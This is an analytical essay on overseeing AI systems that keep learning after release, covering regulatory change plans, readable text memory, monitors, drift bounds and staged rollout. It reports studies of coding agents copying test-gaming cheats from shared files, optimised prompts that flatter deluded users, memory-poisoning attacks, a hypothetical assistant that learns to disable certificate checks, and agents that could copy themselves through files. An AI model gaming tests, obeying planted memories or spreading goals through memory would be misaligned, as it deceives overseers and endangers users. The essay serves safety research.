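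Fibresolve is a locked device. Its update was a new release that the regulator had approved in advance, so it is a runtime change only in a loose sense, if at all. When the FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that all AI devices on the market were locked. There still seems to be no public report of an authorised device that learns continuously in use. The FDA's process therefore offers some evidence that advance approval works for planned retraining, but not yet that it can govern a device that retrains itself.

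Dabek and colleagues attribute the low uptake to unidentified barriers. Manufacturers may find it hard to specify a change and its test years ahead, or many of them may not want to retrain often.

### A sepsis alarm for many hospitals

A hypothetical alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows what advance approval could do for a learning device. The FDA has already authorised software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. In this example, a manufacturer sells the alarm to hospitals across the country. Because patients and laboratory practices differ from place to place, the plan allows automatic retuning at each hospital.

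Before a retuned version goes live, the hospital runs it on records of confirmed sepsis cases that the tuning process has not seen. If the alarm catches k of n cases, its observed sensitivity is p̂ = k/n. The true sensitivity could be lower, because the hospital may have drawn an easy set of cases. The plan therefore uses the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true value of a proportion:

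L = [p̂ + z²/2n − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96. The update may take effect only if L is at least 0.85.

At one hospital, the retuned alarm catches 180 of 200 cases. The bound is (0.9 + 0.0096 − 0.0427)/1.0192, or about 0.851, and the update passes. At a smaller hospital, it catches 90 of 100. The bound is (0.9 + 0.0192 − 0.0619)/1.0384, or about 0.826, and the update fails. Both alarms caught 90% of cases, but the smaller hospital had half as many cases, so its alarm would have needed to catch 92 of them to pass.

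This rule rarely passes weak alarms. One with a true sensitivity of exactly 0.85 would pass only about 3% of the time at either hospital, although a hospital that retunes every month gets repeated chances to pass one by luck. The rule also rejects many good alarms. An alarm that truly catches 90% of cases would pass about 56% of the time with 200 test cases and 32% with 100. It would need roughly 370 cases to pass 80% of the time.

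Local tuning is therefore hardest to approve for a small hospital with unusual patients, which may have the strongest reason to retune but has the fewest cases to test with. It could pool its cases with those of similar hospitals, but the results would then reveal less about its own patients.

The manufacturer's plan would have to set a limit on false alarms as well as on sensitivity, because an alarm that goes off for every patient catches every case. Hospitals would also need to agree on how to decide who had sepsis, and the alarm itself could make this harder. If it prompts early treatment and the patient never becomes clearly septic, the hospital may record a correct alarm as a false one.

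### What could replace the pass mark for a general assistant

These difficulties are manageable because the alarm only has to sound or stay silent for each patient, and two error rates measure most of what matters about its performance. A general-purpose assistant answers questions on any subject, and training a model on one subject can change its answers on others, as emergent misalignment showed. The assistant's developer therefore cannot define a region of acceptable changes just by describing the data for the next update.

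The FDA faces a version of this problem with medical devices built on generative AI, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper on them. The paper seeks public comment on 26 questions and is not guidance, according to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). It includes a proposal to judge risk partly by how strongly a tool directs its user, or acts without one, and partly by how much harm a wrong output could do (Covington, 2026). AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* reports that the agency suggests assessing competency through benchmarks and then confirming the results in clinical use, instead of setting a single accuracy standard. By the autumn, the FDA had received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

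A change plan for a general assistant could use the same approach. The developer would agree on a broad set of tests covering useful abilities, refusals, privacy and so on, and each update would have to do as well as the approved version on all of them. This is the most plausible substitute for a single pass mark, but a harmless update could easily fail by chance. If there are 40 independent tests and a harmless update has a 95% chance of passing each one, its chance of passing all 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The developer can reduce these false failures by running far more test cases or, more cheaply, by tolerating larger drops in performance.

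Even a very large set of tests would cover only a sample of what an assistant does. The developer would also know the tests long before making the update, and could start training the assistant to pass them. An evaluator could keep some questions secret and replace them regularly without changing the required standard. That would help, but the evaluator would still have to decide which abilities and tendencies to test.

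The best defence of advance approval is that a regulator rarely has to approve a general model for everything. A hospital might use one only to draft discharge summaries, where reviewers can count omitted drugs and invented diagnoses. The FDA seems to be thinking along these lines. Its discussion paper raises the possibility of letting a general model's developer file information with the agency that device makers could rely on. Filing would not authorise any use of the model, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

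Such a plan could also cover the payments company's coding assistant. The company might approve nightly retraining of the adapter, provided each new version completes a fixed set of coding tasks and introduces no more security faults than the original. Tuesday night's adapter would probably have failed if the faults tested for included skipped certificate checks, but it might have passed if nobody had thought to include them. The plan would also have to cover the memory file, because Monday's note there took effect without any retraining.

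Narrow deployment works as a reply only if the deployment is actually narrow. A discharge-summary tool that accepts any typed request is still a general assistant. The hospital also needs control over the underlying model, because if the supplier replaces it, the hospital is no longer using what it tested. The hospital could list such a replacement as a planned change, but it would need to describe the change in specific, testable terms. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan under the FDA's scheme is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning" or for unrestricted model replacement.

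Many general models in commercial use could probably meet these conditions if their owners were willing to restrict them. But a personal assistant could not meet them while its owner uses it for tax questions, recipes and a dispute with a landlord, because it has no single job to test and what counts as an improvement depends partly on the person it works for.

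## The case for learning only in forms people can read, separate and remove

A personal assistant has no single job it can be tested on, but its owner can still check what it has learned if the lessons are written in words. Some researchers would therefore let deployed systems learn mainly through written memories, skill files and instructions, which people can read, keep apart from the rest of the system, and delete. Changes to the weights would be few and small. This approach restricts the form of a change but leaves its content fairly open, so nobody has to list acceptable lessons in advance.

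*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), a sequence of posts by Rohan Subramani and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, makes the case at length.

### Legible and bounded updates

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the sequence, sorts updates by two properties. An update is legible if people can read what the system has learned, and opaque if they cannot. Updates are bounded if they can take the system only a limited distance from the version evaluators tested, and unbounded if they can take it arbitrarily far. Both properties come in degrees. Text is usually legible and weights are usually opaque, although researchers may learn to interpret some changes to weights.

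One reason to keep what agents learn in a readable form is that learning is likely to change what they aim for. Before release, a developer can choose training tasks that reward good behaviour. After release, an agent learns from whatever job it has, and some jobs reward manipulation. An agent may also notice that its instructions conflict, settle on a new priority and save that conclusion for later sessions. If it saves the conclusion in words, a person or a monitoring model has a chance of finding it. A filter can also check the few sentences the agent kept, instead of everything it saw.

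Being able to read what a system has saved does not by itself keep its behaviour close to what was tested. Suppose a system's weights are fixed and evaluators tested it with no saved text. Once it saves text, its replies depend on that text as well as on the weights and the input. People can read the text to learn what the system has stored, but reading it does not limit how far the replies can move from those tested. Shao and colleagues' coding agent, for example, refused far less once it could draw on its own saved strategies.

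If the weights θ stay fixed, emptying the text memory m guarantees that replies again come from p(· | θ, ∅, x), the distribution that evaluators tested. Reloading a checkpoint does the same for retrained weights, but it discards everything the system has learned since that checkpoint. With text, operators can delete one lesson and keep the others.

Supporters also have a reason to want text memory adopted early, because that would make a later switch to an opaque design harder to justify. Developers who build around text memory will write software that sorts, searches and shares text, and they will read the memories to find out why an agent went wrong. A company that switched would have to replace those tools and give up that way of finding faults. A design that learned much better would probably still be worth the switch.

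### How each form works and how people remove it

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe an assistant's memory with three functions. A writer W decides what to save from the user's input U, a retriever R picks out entries relevant to a later input U′, and the language model G produces the reply y. If M is the store, then

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

In some assistants, the model writes memory entries by calling a tool. In others, a separate program processes the conversation and selects what to keep. The retriever often converts entries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then selects the entries closest in meaning to the new request. An entry can therefore have no effect for months, until someone raises a related subject. Once an entry is deleted from the store, the retriever can no longer return it.

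A skill file describes when to use a procedure, which steps to follow and what the agent needs to know, and people can remove the skill by deleting the file. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested such files on 20 tasks that agents could not reliably do unaided. An agent solved about 10% of cases without skills and 74.5% with human-written skills. The best automatic method closed about 45% of that gap. Agents kept improving their files when they revised them with outside feedback, but not when they relied on their own feedback.

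Prompt optimisation uses the results of many trials to improve a model's standing instructions. In an early example, *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), a model improved instructions for 23 reasoning tasks. Biddulph and Carroll used a newer method, GEPA, in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026). An executor model does the tasks, and a more capable optimiser model rewrites the executor's instructions.

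GEPA runs the executor on a small batch of tasks and shows the optimiser the current prompt, the responses and their scores. The optimiser revises the prompt, and the executor retries the same batch with the new version. If the average score rises, GEPA tests the new prompt on a separate set of tasks and adds it to a pool of candidates. It chooses the next prompt to revise from those that score best on at least one task, so that one early success does not stop it from exploring other approaches. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score.

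GEPA never changes the model's weights, so whatever it learns has to be in the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll used this to study reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended job) in three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In one, the executor scored well by agreeing with users' delusional ideas, but only if the users trusted AI uncritically. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* reproduces an optimised prompt containing the full strategy, which is to look through the user's history, classify the user as a sceptic or a believer, and debunk or confirm the idea accordingly. Models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning disclosed the cheating less consistently in their written reasoning.

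The researchers then had another model delete the offending instructions. Cheating fell, and performance on the intended task improved. This was easier than it would be in practice, because in most runs the researchers told the optimiser to look for exploits, and they told the editing model which exploit to remove. Someone reading an unfamiliar prompt would not have that hint. In two of the three tasks, no prompt fully matched the score from reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many trials.

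An adapter is easy to separate and remove, but nobody can read it. Engineers usually build one by leaving a weight matrix W alone and adding the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, the adapter has 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. Training changes only B and A, so engineers can recover W exactly by dropping the BA term.

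Paula and colleagues found with Gemma that even a small adapter can have a large effect. A developer could measure an adapter's drift on a set of reference prompts and reject it if the drift exceeds a limit, but the limit would hold only for those prompts. An adapter also mixes its lessons together. At the payments company, the engineers could delete the line about certificate checks and keep the rest of the memory file. To remove that lesson from the adapter, they would have to discard all of Tuesday night's training.

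### Choosing where to store a change

*Organized Plasticity for Cost-Bounded Continual Adaptation* proposes spreading lasting changes over four places instead of retraining the main model after every failure. Input stabilisation cleans up the system's observations before the model processes them. Skill compilation turns repeated successes into routines that use few resources, and memory consolidation retains reusable knowledge. Executive control adjusts how the system routes tasks and when it updates. In a small test on changing visual scenes, input stabilisation, skill compilation and executive control improved the balance between accuracy and resource use in different ways, while the main model stayed fixed.

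The proposal is mainly about cost, but it also recommends judging each change by where it is stored and what side effects it has, which is useful for safety. At the payments company, certificate checks failed on only one test server. Engineers could have fixed the server's certificate or given the assistant a skill file for that server alone. Instead, the assistant put a general instruction in a memory file that forty programmers shared, which was probably the readable place with the widest side effects.

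### Keeping users and instances apart

The simplest form of separation gives each user their own store. The retriever searches only M_u, the store for user u, so no other user's entries can reach the model through memory. This guarantee holds as long as the software selects the right store. Adapters can work the same way. A server keeps one shared copy of W and adds B_uA_u when user u sends a request. Resets separate an agent from its own past, since each new instance starts from the tested model and a set of approved files.

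Separation is inefficient because each instance has to learn the same lessons for itself. The LessWrong sequence says that agents that learn on the job will probably share memories or even weight updates, and it gives as an early example the instruction file that several Claude Code agents read while working on one task. It warns that goals could spread between instances through shared memory, and cites the safety researcher Alex Mallen's argument that goals involving long-term influence are especially likely to spread because an agent that has them has a reason to pass them on. That is a conjecture about future systems, but there is now experimental evidence that a simpler kind of bad behaviour spreads through shared text.

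In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit a test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. The agents' weights were fixed. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file of its teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in that file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

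Correcting the label helped only partly. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the file cheated. Vaid did not test deleting rejected cheats. Deletion would probably work better than a label, because very few agents in large teams cheated when the file was empty. Companies could keep rejected work in an archive that auditors can read but agents can't.

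Resets look promising. Some agents saw an accepted cheat and then went on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty file. Of these, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the bad example's effect came through the conversation, and little of it carried over in the notes.

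Vaid also ran networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds, but on the second problem every agent followed the rule.

The size of the effect depended on the model. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. The tasks were also unusual because honest agents could not pass them, so the cheat gave other agents a working method as well as a bad example. A shared memory of ordinary coding advice might spread far less misconduct.

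### Readable text can have unexpected effects

People may understand every word of a memory and still not know what it will make the system do. Vaid found that 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included a sentence saying that code counted as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty file and no such sentence. The sentence was true and did not suggest cheating, so a reviewer could easily have approved it.

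Biddulph and Carroll ran into the same problem when they edited prompts. In a few cases, the editing model removed the description of an exploit but left fragments that still encouraged it. One fragment, an instruction to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance", tended to make the executor confirm users' delusions with pseudoscience. Even instructions that were close in meaning produced noticeably different accuracy in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*.

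Agents may also ignore what they have learned. In one set of results from Zhong and colleagues, the solving agent used 83% of the skills from a structured writing process but solved 17% of the cases. It used 49% of the skills written with a teacher's help and solved 34%. On open-ended tasks, learned skills sometimes made performance worse.

People may also not read the text. *PrefPO*, which introduces another prompt optimisation method, reports that existing methods could produce prompts 14.7 times their original length, or with 34% repetitive content. The reasons for each revision may also be unclear. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) describes a school mathematics test in which GEPA made a defective starting prompt worse, reducing accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50%. A method that labelled and tested a hypothesis about each failure reached 87.57% from the same prompt.

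Supporters can accept all this and still prefer text, because an opaque update has the same unpredictable effects and reviewers cannot read it. Biddulph and Carroll showed that developers can often shorten a prompt substantially without lowering its score, so the remaining instructions are more likely to matter. Developers could also test how a system behaves with and without a new entry. But reading is then one check among several, and supporters have to give up the idea that a legible update is safe once somebody has read it.

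### False memories and easy copies

Attackers can exploit text memory too. In an attack that Pulipaka and colleagues studied, an outsider puts instructions in a document or web page, and an assistant that reads it saves a false memory about its user. The memory may have no effect until a later conversation, when the malicious document is no longer present. GPT-5.5 saved the false memories in up to 99.8% of tests and the open model Kimi K2.6 in 95%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 15 of the 200 tests of agents' actions. Once the system had retrieved a false memory, agents took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of evaluations. When a separate program managed the memory, the attack succeeded at every stage in 41–74% of the tests of conversational behaviour.

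*MemPoison* (2026) reports a similar vulnerability across ten agents. With clean memories, the agents answered 91–97% of questions correctly, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the vulnerability. Poisoned memories shifted 55–67% of responses towards the attacker's target. Entries from other agents or tools did more damage than entries from users, which is another reason to be careful about sharing.

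An attack of this kind has to get through every stage, so its chance of success is

P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

With invented values of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.7, the attack succeeds about 53% of the time. If users had to approve every memory that came from an outside document, and caught nine false ones in ten, the success rate would fall to about 5%. Catching that many would be difficult. A false memory can be as bland as a preference for one brand of drink, so users need to see where each memory came from as well as what it contains. They may also stop paying attention after many approvals.

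Attackers can also corrupt weights, as the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards suggests, so the risk of poisoning is a poor reason to prefer weight updates. It is still a reason not to let a system write to its own memory without any check.

Text is also easy to copy. The LessWrong sequence concedes that if everything an agent has learned is in files, the agent could reproduce itself by copying them into new agents, without stealing any weights. It still treats goals spreading through shared memory that nobody can read as the bigger concern. That seems right as far as detection goes, since people can search for copied text. But copying makes removal harder, because someone who deletes a harmful memory has to find every copy, including paraphrases in other agents' notes.

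### Whether text is enough

This case assumes that a system can learn what it needs through text. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) argues that giving a model new ways of thinking requires changing its weights, not just adding information to its context. In Byrnes's thought experiment, a developer trains a language model on data with all linear algebra removed, then puts linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

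The argument depends on the fact that a language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of earlier ones. Concepts in linear algebra build on each other, so understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices. If understanding these concepts takes more steps than the model has layers, one pass is too short, and the next pass begins with the same weights. Byrnes thinks notes would not help, because they would just be more text for the model to understand, like the textbook. A human student can return to her notes and understand them better because studying has changed her brain.

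One commenter replied that writing removes the limit on the number of steps. A model can put a conclusion from its last layer into words, and its first layer can use those words on the next pass. With enough reinforcement learning, it might learn to write explanations that suit its own early layers. Byrnes answered that this works only if some text could explain eigenvectors, within a single pass, to a model with no prior exposure to linear algebra, and he doubted that any such text exists. The commenter thought such a text might exist for a near-future model. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes wrote in March 2026, and a full version would require training a large model from scratch.

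Even if Byrnes is right, most deployed systems may not need this kind of learning. An assistant that picks up a company's coding conventions combines ideas its model already has. The commenter suggested that automating AI research might not require learning as deep as that needed to invent linear algebra. The LessWrong sequence suggests that bounded and legible updates may be enough for most learning on the job, but the hardest work, such as research in mathematics or cancer, could require unbounded changes to weights.

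A mixed design might recover some of the lost ability. Another commenter on Byrnes's post described Doc-to-LoRA, a method from Sakana AI in which one network generates an adapter for another almost instantly. If a developer kept the source documents as the master copy, people could delete a document and generate a new adapter without it. They would know which documents went into the adapter, but not what the adapter had encoded from them. Byrnes does not count this as real continual learning.

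Competition may determine whether companies adopt opaque updates before the theoretical questions are resolved. According to the sequence, AI companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public agents with unbounded, opaque updates, but open-source developers will probably release some once continual learning is widespread. If those agents perform much better, companies will have an incentive to follow. The sequence also describes a plausible outcome in which companies keep such agents mostly for internal use and release tested snapshots. The public would then use fixed versions, while company staff would work with a system without being able to read what it had learned.

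## The case for continued learning under continuous testing

The most permissive of the four positions would let a deployed system learn in any form, including weight updates that nobody can read, as long as testing never stops. This preserves all the benefits of learning, but testing takes time and the system changes in the meantime, so supporters have to show that testers can keep up.

Pacchiardi and colleagues offer a detailed plan for such testing, though they do not call for unrestricted learning. They agree that testing a system after every change would be ideal, but consider it infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn separately from each user. They propose that evaluators map the paths a system's behaviour could take before they release it, then forecast which path each copy in use is likely to follow. The case for unrestricted learning depends largely on how well evaluators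 can map and forecast these changes.

### Mapping paths and forecasting them

Evaluators would do the mapping in what Pacchiardi and colleagues call a trajectory elicitation sandbox, where copies of the system go through long periods of simulated use and learn from it as they would in deployment. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause learning to test each copy's capabilities and propensities. The results show how each copy changes over time. Across many copies, they also show how often ordinary use leads to harmful capabilities or propensities, and how much effort an attacker would need to produce them in a well-behaved copy.

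Evaluators can write the simulated inputs in advance, which lets them compare conditions or stage attacks. They can also use other models to simulate users who respond to the system's replies. A more independent system might choose some of its own tasks.

At the payments company, for example, evaluators might run 200 copies of the coding assistant through three simulated months, using a test server where certificate checks fail. If the simulated programmers accept any code that runs, as the real ones did, some copies will probably learn to switch the checks off. Weekly tests would reveal this if they included code that connects to a bank.

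Simulated evaluation is informative only if the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system under test and the conditions cover its real use, according to *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions. If one model both writes the code and plays the programmers, it may overlook the same security fault in both roles. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused its internal deployment and concluded that tests should also match the length of real tasks.

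The second tool is a predictive monitor, which uses a system's current state and its expected inputs to forecast its later behaviour. In the notation introduced earlier, with b for the behavioural profile and h for the number of turns ahead, the monitor is a function F such that

b(t+h) ≈ F(z(t), x(t+1), …, x(t+h))

Evaluators can train F on the sandbox runs without having to understand the weights. Each run supplies examples of a state, the interactions that followed and the profile the evaluators measured afterwards. The monitor's probabilities should be calibrated, so that about one in ten of the changes it rates at 10% happen. It should also raise an alarm when a path becomes harder to predict or looks like the result of an attack.

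An ordinary output filter does less than a predictive monitor. Its designers tuned it to the released version, so it may flag things the system has since learned to handle and miss new failures. But predictive monitors are at an early stage. Pacchiardi and colleagues give only one example, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up within a conversation. Forecasting the effects of months of memory writing or retraining is much harder.

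### Drift bounds

A company also needs a rule for when to stop and test thoroughly. It could set a drift bound, a limit on how far measured behaviour may move from the last full evaluation before another one is due. If B₀ is the set of measurements at that evaluation, B is the current set and d is a measure of distance, the rule is to re-evaluate whenever

d(B, B₀) > δ

where δ is the bound.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule of this kind for robots that receive new versions of their skills. The measurements include success rate, time taken, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries. After an update, a monitoring program can let the new version continue, restrict it, escalate the case or restore the old version.

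The company has to measure drift from the last full evaluation, or small losses could build up unnoticed, as they could in Microsoft's learning loops. If the coding assistant's refusal rate for malware requests falls by 0.3 percentage points a night and the bound is one point, the rule triggers a re-evaluation on the fourth night. A much tighter bound would need a larger test, because with 1,000 requests and a refusal rate of 99%, chance alone typically moves each result by about 0.3 points.

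A drift bound guarantees a re-evaluation when the chosen measurements move too far, but anything outside those measurements can change unnoticed. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that brought up goblins more often after developers rewarded it for a "nerdy" personality. Nobody would have thought to track mentions of goblins. This example was harmless, but the same pattern appeared in emergent misalignment, where training on insecure code led to hostile answers on other subjects.

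### Growing differences and hidden end states

Pacchiardi and colleagues are frank about what could defeat their plan. A forecast is useful only if similar systems with similar experiences end up behaving similarly, and in many physical systems small differences grow exponentially. If two copies start a distance d₀ apart, their distance after n updates is roughly

dₙ ≈ d₀ · e^(λn)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive in a chaotic system. Suppose differences double with each update. After ten updates they are 1,024 times as large, so evaluators who managed to measure the starting state a thousand times more precisely would be able to forecast only about ten updates further. Weather forecasters face the same limit although they understand the equations well.

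The researchers think chaos is plausible in learning systems, because memory operations and weight updates are complicated and non-linear, but they don't claim to have found it. Randomness in the updates would not remove the problem. Users might stabilise a system by pulling it back to familiar behaviour, or they might make it less stable.

A learning system might also have several attractors, which are states it settles into and tends not to leave. Which one it reaches depends on where it starts and what happens to it. The coding assistant could plausibly have two. In one, it writes code without certificate checks, programmers accept the code because it runs, and each night's training strengthens the habit. In the other, somebody fixes the test server's certificate in the first week, the assistant keeps the checks on, and programmers accept that code. A sandbox where somebody always fixes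 the certificate would show only the second.

Rare end states are easy to miss even in a realistic sandbox. If one history in 500 leads to a bad end state, the chance that none of 200 simulated copies reaches it is 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 67%. Evaluators would need about 1,500 copies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At the same rate, about 200 of 100,000 users would end up with a badly behaved assistant.

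Evaluators can show that either problem exists much more easily than they can show that it doesn't. If two copies start almost identical and end up far apart, that is evidence of sensitivity, and if one copy settles into a new pattern, evaluators have found a new end state. But no number of runs without such results can establish that neither problem exists under untested conditions. Attackers make this worse because they deliberately search for unusual inputs, so a bad state that is rare in ordinary use may not be rare under attack. The bad behaviour may also persist after the attacker has gone.

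### Making learning easier to predict

Pacchiardi and colleagues respond that developers can choose update mechanisms that evaluators can forecast. One option is a contractive update rule, which shrinks differences between copies instead of enlarging them. For two states z and w that receive the same experience e, the rule satisfies

d(U(z, e), U(w, e)) ≤ c · d(z, w), with c < 1

so after n shared experiences the distance is at most cⁿ times what it was. With c = 0.9, a difference shrinks to less than a tenth of its size after 22 updates.

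If a developer could prove that this inequality holds for every state, the proof would guarantee that small errors in measuring the state fade and that copies with the same experiences converge. Lessons would also fade. If one copy had learned something that another hadn't, that difference would shrink too, so the lesson would survive only if later experience kept repeating it. That may suit a coding assistant that sees its team's conventions every day, but it would be a poor way to remember a customer's allergy. Convergence also doesn't guarantee safety, because the copies could all converge on bad behaviour.

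Choosing what drives a system's learning involves a similar trade-off. Rewarding a system for seeking novelty takes it into regions that evaluators would otherwise never see, but makes its path more sensitive to small differences. Rewarding it for avoiding surprise steadies it, but may leave it in a state it can't easily escape.

Gated adaptation limits how much experience a system can accumulate to the range in which forecasts of its behaviour are reliable. If a monitor's forecasts are reliable for 50 sessions, the system could learn for 50 and then wait for a test. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest circuit-breakers that pause or roll back learning when a monitor can no longer predict the system or detects that it is heading somewhere the sandbox never explored. A pause is easier to guarantee than a rollback because the software only has to stop writing changes, but it leaves in place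 whatever the system has already learned.

These remedies bring the permissive position closer to the others. A system that may learn for 50 sessions before a compulsory test is similar to a frozen system with short release cycles, except that it changes between tests. The researchers accept that their measures are voluntary and that only some developers will adopt them in response to market and reputational pressure.

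### Releasing one update in stages

When a company retrains one model for everyone, it can release each update in stages. It first tests the new version in a sandbox, on normal tasks and on disturbances such as delays and broken tools. It then does a shadow run, where the new version receives the same live inputs as the current one but its outputs have no effect. If the two versions do not differ in worrying ways, the company releases the new one to a small share of users and later to everyone, while monitoring it and keeping the old version ready.

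OpenAI has developed something close to a shadow run for language models. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how its researchers take recent conversations, remove identifying details and run a candidate model on them before release. This gives a more realistic mix of requests than a hand-written test. However, OpenAI acknowledges that labs usually cannot share private conversations with outside evaluators, so the method favours developers.

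A shadow run shows what the new version would have done next, without showing the consequences. At the payments company, engineers could see that Tuesday night's adapter proposed code without certificate checks, but not whether programmers would have accepted that code and so added more like it to the training data. The company can find that out only through a limited release, which exposes real people to the fault.

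A limited release also has to be large enough to reveal rare faults. If an update causes serious harm in one conversation in 10,000, the company needs to test it in about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. One per cent of Cursor Tab's 400 million daily requests would pass that number within minutes. If the payments company's assistant handled 2,000 requests a day and the engineers sent a tenth of them to a new adapter, reaching 30,000 would take 150 days, and the nightly job would have produced 150 more adapters by then.

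At each stage, testers should set a separate limit for each property that matters, because a good average can hide a loss. Thomson Reuters retrained an open model from Alibaba for legal and other professional work. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) report in *Thomson* that the model's overall average rose from 73.0 to 78.5, while its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. Its safety average rose from 71.4 to 83.6 because of a large gain in political neutrality, even though robustness, one of the safety measures, fell from 66.7 to 60.3. This was an ordinary release, not a runtime change, but a nightly gate that checked only averages would have let a similar update through.

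Staged release works less well when each user's system learns separately, because a change can't be tried on a small group of other users first. Catching harmful changes then depends mostly on sandboxes and monitors, which cost money to run. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) described evaluators struggling with the pace of development and soaring computing costs, even though most of the models they test don't change between releases.

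### What gates caught and missed on simulated robots

There is little direct evidence on how well gates work over repeated updates. Some of the most useful comes from *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, in which Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated two-armed robot to insert a peg into a hole. They ran 13 rounds of training for each of four random seeds, the starting numbers for a program's random choices. In rounds 5, 8 and 11, they replaced the newly trained version with one they had damaged by adding noise to its parameters. This produced twelve damaged versions for each release policy they tested.

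One policy tested each new version before release. It ran the new and current versions through 30 fresh trials each, and approved the new one only if its average reward was no more than 10% lower. The policy rejected all twelve damaged versions, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers had calibrated the damage to exceed the limit comfortably. In the tests, the damage reduced the reward by between 16% and 36%.

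The gate also rejected 22.5% of the versions that nobody had tampered with. Some of those rejections may have been right, since ordinary training can make a skill worse, but the researchers had no independent way of knowing which versions were sound. The rate was zero for two seeds, 40% for a third and 50% for the fourth. A company using such a gate could lose almost none of its updates or half of them, and might not know which to expect.

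Under another policy, every version went straight into use, and a detector restored the previous one if reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. The detector raised no false alarms and caught nine of the twelve damaged versions. The three it missed all came from one seed, and their rewards were 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4% below that median, within the tolerance. When the researchers reduced the added noise to two-fifths of its original strength or less, the detector never responded. At seven-tenths, it responded for only two of the four seeds.

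Both thresholds therefore allow small losses by design. The gate also compares each version only with the one before it, so five successive losses of 9% would each pass and together leave the robot with 62% of its original reward.

The same researchers also built a safety shield, a program that screens each movement before the robot makes it. On five of six tasks, the shield removed at least 98% of rule violations, but it did so by cancelling nearly every movement, because the researchers had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace. They scored the shield on violations and not on completed tasks, so a robot that never moved would have received a perfect score. The robots had hardly ever succeeded without the shield either, so the result shows a flaw in the scoring more than a loss of work. A company that tests its chatbot only for harmful answers could make the same mistake,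 since a chatbot that refuses everything would pass.

The staged-release study by Qin and colleagues used a different simulation, in which a robot arm grasped, aligned and placed objects. The researchers prepared 18 good updates and 24 faulty ones. The checks before activation admitted all the good updates and blocked 18 of the faulty ones. The six that got through were close to the threshold. In a separate comparison of sandbox tests and shadow runs, 40% of all detections came only from the shadow run, including every case in which a new version retried actions erratically.

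In the main experiment, the researchers ran six rounds of updates on 15 seeds. By the last round, robots that received every update immediately completed 72.9% of tasks, compared with 67.4% under staged release and 65.5% for robots that never changed. Immediate updating led to unsafe activations in 60% of cases in that round, while staged release led to none in any round.

On average, immediate updating gained 7.4 points over fixed skills and staged release gained 1.9, about a quarter as much. These averages suggest that staged release loses most of the benefit of upgrading, although the researchers conclude that it keeps most of it. Results under immediate updating varied so widely between runs that the true share could be quite different. But supporters of continuous testing say that it preserves the benefits of learning, and on these figures staged release did only slightly better than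 no learning.

Neither study involved a language model or real users, and the researchers designed the faults themselves, so the detection rates can't be applied directly to a coding assistant. The detector missed every fault in one run and none in the others. That pattern is more likely to carry over, because any fixed threshold will do badly on a system whose faults tend to fall just below it.

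### How missed updates add up

A gate that works well on one update can still fail over a year. Let n be the number of updates, h the chance that an update is harmful and m the chance that the tests miss a harmful one. The expected number of harmful updates that get through is nhm. If updates are independent and these chances stay the same, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − hm)ⁿ

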